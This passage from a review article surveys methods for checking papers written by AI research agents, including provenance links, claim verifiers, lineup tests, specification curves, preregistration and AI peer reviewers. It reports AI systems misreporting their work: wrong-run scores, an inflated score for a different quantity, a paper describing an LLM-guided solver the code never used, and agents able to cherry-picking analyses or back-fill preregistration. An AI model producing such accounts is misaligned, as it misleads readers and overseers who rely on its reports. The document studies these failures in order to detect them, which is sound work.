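A checker that runs after the text is written has to infer which result a sentence refers to. The agent could instead record this when it writes the sentence. Some systems, including the second version of The AI Scientist, already do this for plotted data.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that checks where the numbers in a paper's text come from. Before the model writes the results section, the software gives every number in the tables a unique label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it writes, and a program checks that the two agree. If the model needs a number that must be calculated, such as a percentage from two counts, it writes a formula and the software does the arithmetic. If it needs a number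 it doesn't have, it writes "[unknown]", which stops the run.

A reader of the finished paper can click on a number to reach the table it came from, then the output file, then the lines of code that produced it. This makes mistakes much easier to find but doesn't prevent all of them. The exercise agent could still put the women's 0.27 in a sentence about everyone, with a correct link to the women's row. The program would accept the link, and only a reader who followed it would see the error.

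Ifargan and colleagues report that the system produced papers without major errors in about 80–90% of runs with simple goals. That rate doesn't measure the effect of the links, because most of the papers they evaluated were produced before the links were added. The runs also used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now old. In one set of ten papers, every analysis was correct but two papers misinterpreted the results, and links to the code would not prevent that kind of error. The system produces only text and tables, so it has no figures to check.

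*Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to figures. Its system may use an image-generation model to design a diagram of a method, but it draws every plot of results with code that reads the recorded measurements. Before any experiment runs, the system fixes the layout of the results tables and leaves the cells blank. It can fill a cell only with a number it can trace to a dataset, a configuration, a random seed and an output file. It must also be able to recompute any average from the individual runs. If an experiment can't run, its cells stay blank.

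To test the system's checks, the researchers planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and counted how many it detected:

| Checks in use | Planted claims detected |
|---|---|
| None (a draft written in one pass) | 5 (14%) |
| Automatic checks at each stage | 25 (69%) |
| The same, plus the model reviewing its own edits | 29 (81%) |
| The same, plus separate reviewers looking for faults | 33 (92%) |

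The first set of checks accounted for most of the difference. But the experiment tested each set as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the plotting rule or the rule about blank cells contributed. Planted claims may also be easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes. A number the agent moved from one row to another has a real source, and the researchers don't report how many of the 36 claims were like this. The reviewers also raised false alarms. Blinded raters confirmed only 42 of the 57 complaints they could judge.

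The most extensive results come from a system built at Google and described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The system requires every claim in a paper to have a recorded chain of evidence. It first writes an outline that tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in a log. A program checks that the source exists and that the main scores match, and a language model looks for contradictions and missing comparisons. The system then writes the paper from this outline. Because rewording can introduce new errors, a "claim verifier" checks the draft against the tagged sources, and a model corrects or removes the sentences that fail.

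The researchers compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five computer-systems problems, such as scheduling database transactions. Each system wrote 15 papers. For 12 of them, the researchers reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one in the paper. They couldn't do this for the fifth problem because its scores depended on the speed of the hardware. All 12 of ScientistOne's scores matched, compared with 11, 9, 5 and 5 for the other systems.

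The second version of The AI Scientist had one of the lowest results. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39 for its method, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The 25.39 came from a side experiment that had changed part of the method. The model writing the paper had received summaries from every stage of the work and used a number from the wrong one. Four of the system's seven mismatches had this cause. In one of those four, the paper's score was lower than the real one, so the mistake didn't always make the method look better.

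Another system reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a problem where scores run from 0 to 1. It had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark's score. The paper compared this number with a baseline on the same inflated scale, so its numbers were consistent with each other, and a search of the agent's files could have found the value. Rerunning the code exposed the problem at once because the code crashed.

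Rerunning code is a stronger test than searching files because it doesn't rely on the agent's own records. But this audit checked only one score per paper. The researchers compared each of the other numbers in ScientistOne's papers with the log line its tag pointed to, and 627 of 639 matched. They judge that at most four of the remaining 12 were real errors, and that the others were mistakes in extracting the numbers, such as reading the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result.

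A number can count toward this 98% and still be wrong. The comparison allows a difference of up to 5%, so a reported error rate of 10.4% would pass if the log recorded 10.0%. The system itself also chose which log line to compare with each number, and a match doesn't show that the line describes the same thing as the sentence.

The comparison with other systems also has limits. Meng and colleagues designed both the audit and ScientistOne, the system that did best on it, and they had to adapt the other four systems to problems they weren't built for. They don't report how ScientistOne performs without its claim verifier, so its perfect result can't be credited to the verifier alone. The verifier also let through one paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the submitted code used fixed routing rules and never called a language model.

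Other proposals exist only as designs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep a log in which every claim is a separate record linked to its evidence. In the paper's example, a draft gives a result of 87.4. The agent extracts this as a claim and links it to run 7's results table. A checker finds 84.7 in the table and records a failure with both values and its own version number. Nothing in the log can be overwritten, so the failure stays visible after the agent corrects the sentence. The log would also keep rejected candidates and failed replications, which would help reveal selective reporting.

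The required fields have been listed, but the software to record them isn't ready, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues say no one has yet built or tested this checker. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with such logs than without them, and they expect the hardest problem to be deciding how much detail to record. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that would link every number, plot and table to a version of the code, a fingerprint of the data and a random seed. It also separates evidence from the literature from evidence the agent produced, because citing an earlier paper can't confirm a new measurement.

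## Checking that a claim is no stronger than its evidence

The caption "Exercise and sleep quality show a strong positive relationship (r = 0.20)" can pass every check on where its number came from and still overstate the relationship. To test the word "strong", a checker needs the plotted data, a rule for what counts as strong, and a record of the other analyses the agent tried.

### One caption, checked word by word

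Suppose the full caption reads: "Exercise and sleep quality show a strong positive relationship (r = 0.20, n = 200). The shaded band shows the range of sleep scores at each level of exercise."

The agent should first recompute the numbers from the points in the figure. The source file is less reliable for this, because the script may have dropped people after reading it. A Matplotlib scatterplot stores the coordinates of its points, so a few lines are enough:

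```python
points = ax.collections[0].get_offsets()
x, y = points[:, 0], points[:, 1]
r = np.corrcoef(x, y)[0, 1]
margin = 1.96 / np.sqrt(len(x) - 3)
print(len(x), r, np.tanh(np.arctanh(r) - margin), np.tanh(np.arctanh(r) + margin))
```

This prints 200, 0.20, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.33, so both numbers in the caption are right. If the script had dropped the 38 people who left the snoring question blank, the first number would be 162. If the agent had plotted the averages of ten groups, the first number would be 10, a sign that the correlation doesn't describe individuals.

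Next, the agent works out which kind of band the figure shows. The figure also stores the band's edges, which lie 1.4 points either side of the line at the average level of exercise. A 95% confidence band would have that width, but a band containing most individual scores would extend 10 to 20 points either side, so the caption's second sentence is wrong. When two kinds of band would have similar widths, the agent has to read the code that computed the edges.

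The agent then tests each word about strength or certainty against a rule it wrote down before the analysis. Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on statistical power gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 as conventional values for small, medium and large correlations. If "strong" means "large", the estimate has to reach 0.50, and here even the top of the interval is well below that. "Weak" fits the estimate, but the interval extends slightly past 0.30, so the data don't rule out a medium correlation. If sleep was the only outcome the agent tested, "positive" passes because the whole interval is above zero.

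A corrected caption could read:

> Weekly exercise correlated with sleep quality in 200 adults (r = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.33). Of two people picked at random, the one who exercises more has the better sleep score about 56% of the time. The shaded band is a 95% confidence band for the average score; individual scores vary much more. Sleep was the only outcome tested.

The 56% translates the correlation for readers who don't think in correlations. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, the probability is

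$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which gives 50% for no correlation, 56% for 0.20 and 67% for 0.50.

### Do fixed cut-offs make sense?

No single cut-off for a "strong" correlation suits every field. Cohen offered his numbers as a fallback for researchers with nothing better to go on. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2016) collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses in the psychology of individual differences and found that fewer than 3% reached 0.50. They proposed 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 as small, typical and large. Patrick Schober and colleagues (2018), writing for medical researchers, start "strong" at 0.70 and class a correlation of 0.35 as weak, although it would be large by Gignac and Szodorai's standard.

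A caption doesn't need the word if it gives the number and its interval, and captions have room for both. This works less well in abstracts and conclusions, where readers want to know whether a result matters and a bare "r = 0.20" will mean little to many of them. A writer who keeps the word can say what the result is being compared with, as in "about typical for correlations in this field".

Even a slightly arbitrary rule is useful if the agent has to choose it before seeing the result. Otherwise, the agent can call 0.30 "large" and cite a respectable paper that supports the label.

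A checker can apply the same word-by-word test to a conclusion, but models may overlook adjectives. *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* (Markhasin, 2025) describes a prompt that splits a conclusion into small pieces of information and checks each one against the body of the paper. The test paper's conclusion claimed that "40-fold enriched water" had yielded about 90 mL of a product. The body supported neither "40-fold" nor "90 mL". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught each of them in 19 of 20 runs, while OpenAI's o3 caught "90 mL" in 19 runs but never caught "40-fold". This is one sentence from one paper, and both models are now old, but a checker can skip "strong" in the same way while it verifies the rest of the phrase.

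### Could the pattern be chance?

A caption may also say that a plot "clearly shows" a relationship. The lineup test, which Andreas Buja, Dianne Cook and colleagues proposed in 2009, checks this by hiding the real plot among fakes. For the exercise data, the agent makes 19 fake datasets by keeping everyone's exercise hours and randomly reassigning the sleep scores, which removes any real relationship. It plots each one with the script used for the real data and puts the real plot at a random position among them. Someone who hasn't seen the data then picks the plot that looks most different from the rest. If exercise and sleep are unrelated, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one.

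All 20 plots have the same labels, so a viewer who expects exercise to improve sleep can't use that belief to pick out the real one. This is an advantage over asking a person or a model to describe the real plot alone.

A viewer who could rank correlations perfectly by eye would pick the real exercise plot in about 92% of lineups. Actual viewers would do worse, because the strongest of the shuffled plots typically has a correlation of about 0.15, which looks much like 0.20. If viewers can't pick out the real plot, "clearly" is the wrong word, though the relationship may still exist.

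The shuffled plots have to go through the same steps as the real one. If the agent chose sleep because it had the largest of 20 correlations, each fake must also show the largest of 20 correlations in shuffled data. The perfect viewer would then pick the real plot in only about 18% of lineups, assuming the outcomes are independent. Time series need a different kind of fake, because shuffling the months destroys the resemblance between neighbouring months, so the real series would stand out even without a trend.

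Passing a lineup says little about strength. With enough data, a plot of averages can make a tiny effect easy to spot.

### Showing the other analyses

A specification curve shows where the reported result falls among the results of other defensible analyses. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson set out the method in *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The exercise agent might have three defensible ways to treat people who report 25 hours of exercise a week, two ways to score the sleep questionnaire and four sets of control variables, which makes 24 analyses. It would run them all and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, marking below each one the choices that produced it. If the estimates ran from 0.04 to 0.21 with a median of 0.11, a reader would see that the reported 0.20 was near the top.

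The curve can also show which choice matters most, such as the choice of immigration measure in the persona experiment.

To test all 24 analyses together, the agent shuffles the exercise hours, reruns the analyses and records their median result, then repeats this several hundred times. If shuffled data rarely produce a median as high as 0.11, the evidence for a relationship doesn't depend on one favourable choice.

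Someone has to decide which analyses belong on a specification curve, so an agent could fill it with near-copies of a favoured analysis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, similarly consider stability across specifications an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking, because the researcher still chooses the robustness checks.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

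Preregistering an analysis plan works best when the data don't exist yet. An agent that already has the data can run the analysis first, then write and register a plan that matches what it did. A plan can also be biased from the start, as Claude Code's decision rules may have been in the immigration study.

The problem is worse when a language model labels the data, as in the sleep-diary example, because a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels give the desired answer. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers finalize the procedure using current models, then preregister it along with precise criteria for which future models qualify. The researchers would then run the real analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they couldn't have tuned the prompt to that model.

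The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI, and the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time, so a higher share would make a non-existent diet intervention look effective. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

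On the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model released, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diet task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. The protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the same model.

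The bar for a hack on the diet task was very low, though, since the second day had to win only 53% of the time. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59%, and only 2 of the 44 hacks reached that. Of all 184 valid results on this task, 24% crossed the 53% line, close to the 27% of hacks that carried over. A prompt's success on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting its success on the next. That supports the protocol, but it also suggests that many of the "hacks" were small fluctuations. The experiment provides less evidence about prompts that push every model strongly in one direction, such as one that defines "slept well" too loosely.

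### Automatic checks of text against figures

In 2023, Huang and colleagues built ChartVE, an early automatic check of whether a chart supports a sentence, a task called visual entailment. They trained a small chart-reading model on more than 500,000 pairs of charts and sentences. The true sentences came from existing captions and question-and-answer datasets. To make false ones, they swapped in another value or label from the chart's data table, replaced words such as "increase" with their opposites, or used a sentence from a different chart. ChartVE scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and a caption gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence.

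The checker's scores for captions written by GPT-4V and Bard had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4V checked the same captions, its correlation was 0.16. The method for generating false sentences also left out magnitude errors, such as "sharply decreasing" for a gradual fall.

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) built *PRISMM-Bench* from real errors rather than artificial ones. They searched peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025 and confirmed 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had pointed out. About 22% were mismatches between a figure and the text, and 24% were inside a single figure. Models had to pick the correct description of an inconsistency from four options, choose a fix, or match two conflicting elements.

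The best model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, averaged 53.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified 64% of the inconsistencies when shown only the relevant excerpts but 47% when given the whole paper. An agent system should therefore give its checker one figure with its caption and the sentences that cite it.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the question reveals that something is wrong. It also can't measure false alarms, and the wording of the options can give away the answer. In an early version, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 57.6% right without seeing any of the paper. Rewriting the options in a uniform format cut this to 34%.

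### AI reviewers on whole papers

A reviewer of a real paper doesn't know in advance whether it contains an error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best but found only 21% of the errors, and about 94% of the problems it flagged were not among the 91. It found none of the duplicated figures, although GPT-4.1, which did worse overall, found 44% of them when given four attempts.

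Newer models perform much better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors, including false claims and faulty reasoning, in papers from eight fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and ran each reviewer on clean copies to count false alarms. One of the reviewers they tested, Skepthical, is their own system, which uses several models and checks calculations with code.

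| Study | Best reviewer | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 21% | About 94% of flags matched no known error |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | No rate, but among users' most common complaints |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% of flags on clean papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% | 13% of flags on clean papers |

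Part of the rise from 21% must come from better models, but the tasks also differ. Son and colleagues used errors that had made it into published papers, while the others planted errors, which may be easier to find. The false-alarm rates aren't comparable either, because Son and colleagues counted every flagged error that wasn't on their list as false, while Zubeldia and colleagues counted only those that other models or automatic checks classed as clearly wrong.

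When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code for a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without writing scripts to check the numbers, and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions and the same tools, it wrote those scripts and found 61%.

These scores mostly concern errors with a definite answer, such as a wrong sign or an abstract that contradicts the results. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out interpretive judgement. The closest test of overclaiming is *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers with one altered finding, result or conclusion each. The best system found 27% of the alterations, and the ones it missed often involved inconsistent numbers or the direction of cause and effect. Sometimes the error appeared in its working notes but not in its review. That system runs on a small model, so a leading model might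 do considerably better. OpenAIReview, which is prompted to look for overstated claims, found 68% of faulty-reasoning errors, compared with 37% for a single general prompt.

Omissions are even harder to catch. Together, the reviewers in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. One paper had lost its preregistration details and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about them. An agent that plots the best of 20 outcomes and doesn't mention the other 19 leaves the same kind of gap. A mandatory form would help, because if every caption needs an entry for "number of outcomes tested", readers can see when it has been left blank.

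### What scientists think of AI reviews

Planted errors can't show whether a reviewer's other comments are any good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, was significant and gave enough evidence.

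The criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer were rated correct 92% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2, 84% for Claude and 82% for Gemini. But the correct AI criticisms were more often significant. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% met all three standards, compared with 48% of the best human reviewers'. The AI agents could raise at most five points per paper while people had no limit, so people may have included more minor ones.

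About one GPT-5.2 criticism in seven was therefore wrong or unclear. This is a more realistic guide to how often false alarms occur than the 3% above, because experts in each field judged the criticisms. One of the main causes was a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, which a reviewer needs to know to decide whether 0.20 is "strong for this field". The scientists themselves agreed only 60% of the time on how significant a criticism was.

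Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Adding a second model still helps, as Litvak's pooled result shows, but adds less variety than adding a person. The study rated the criticisms that reviewers made, so it can't show how many overclaims they all missed.

### Can readers catch the mismatch?

If every earlier check fails, a reader can still compare the caption with the plot, but experiments suggest that many won't notice a problem. *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2018) showed people the same charts under titles slanted towards opposite sides. Viewers took opposing messages from the same chart and still tended to believe it was neutral, though the titles had no significant effect on their attitudes to the topic.

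A second study, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019), tested larger mismatches between titles and charts. Some titles stressed a different point from the one the chart highlighted, and others contradicted the chart. More people noticed bias when the title contradicted the chart, but most still considered the chart impartial. When participants later recalled the chart's message, their answers matched the title more often than the data.

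In *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions* (2021), Dae Hyun Kim, Vidya Setlur and Maneesh Agrawala asked people to mark the most noticeable features of line charts, then wrote captions about features of varying prominence. Captions about prominent features shaped what readers took as the main message, but when a caption described an inconspicuous feature, readers tended to report a more prominent one instead. The experiment shows how readers divide their attention, but because the captions described features that were really there, it did not test whether readers detect false statements.

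Readers seem especially likely to miss a false "strong". The word doesn't contradict the plot, and the exercise figure's most prominent feature is a rising line, which agrees with "positive relationship". Trained readers who know that something is wrong do better. In the *PRISMM-Bench* study, eight experienced researchers identified 78% of the inconsistencies from excerpts and 65% from whole papers, although they answered only ten questions each.

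### Matching errors to checks

| Error | Check that can catch it | What the check lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A number from the wrong run or group | Trace it to a labelled result, or rerun the code | The right number with too strong a word |
| A wrong sample size or band label | Recompute both from the plotted points and edges | Faulty data, such as filled-in sleep scores |
| A wrong direction or trend | Compare the sentence with the fitted slope, and have a second model describe the plot without its labels | A trend that holds over only part of the range |
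| "Strong" for a weak effect | Apply a rule fixed in advance, or give the number instead | A rule that doesn't suit the field |
| "Clearly" for a pattern that could be chance | A lineup test | Tiny effects that a large sample makes visible |
| The best of many analyses | A full log with a specification curve | Runs missing from the log, and a biased choice of specifications |
| A plan changed after seeing the results | Preregistration | A plan biased from the start |
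| Labels tuned by trying models and prompts | Preregistration for the next model | Prompts that bias every model the same way |
| A causal claim or a wider population in the conclusion | An AI reviewer told to look for overstatement, then an expert in the field | Errors that the reviewer shares with the writer |
| A missing disclosure | A form with required entries | False entries |
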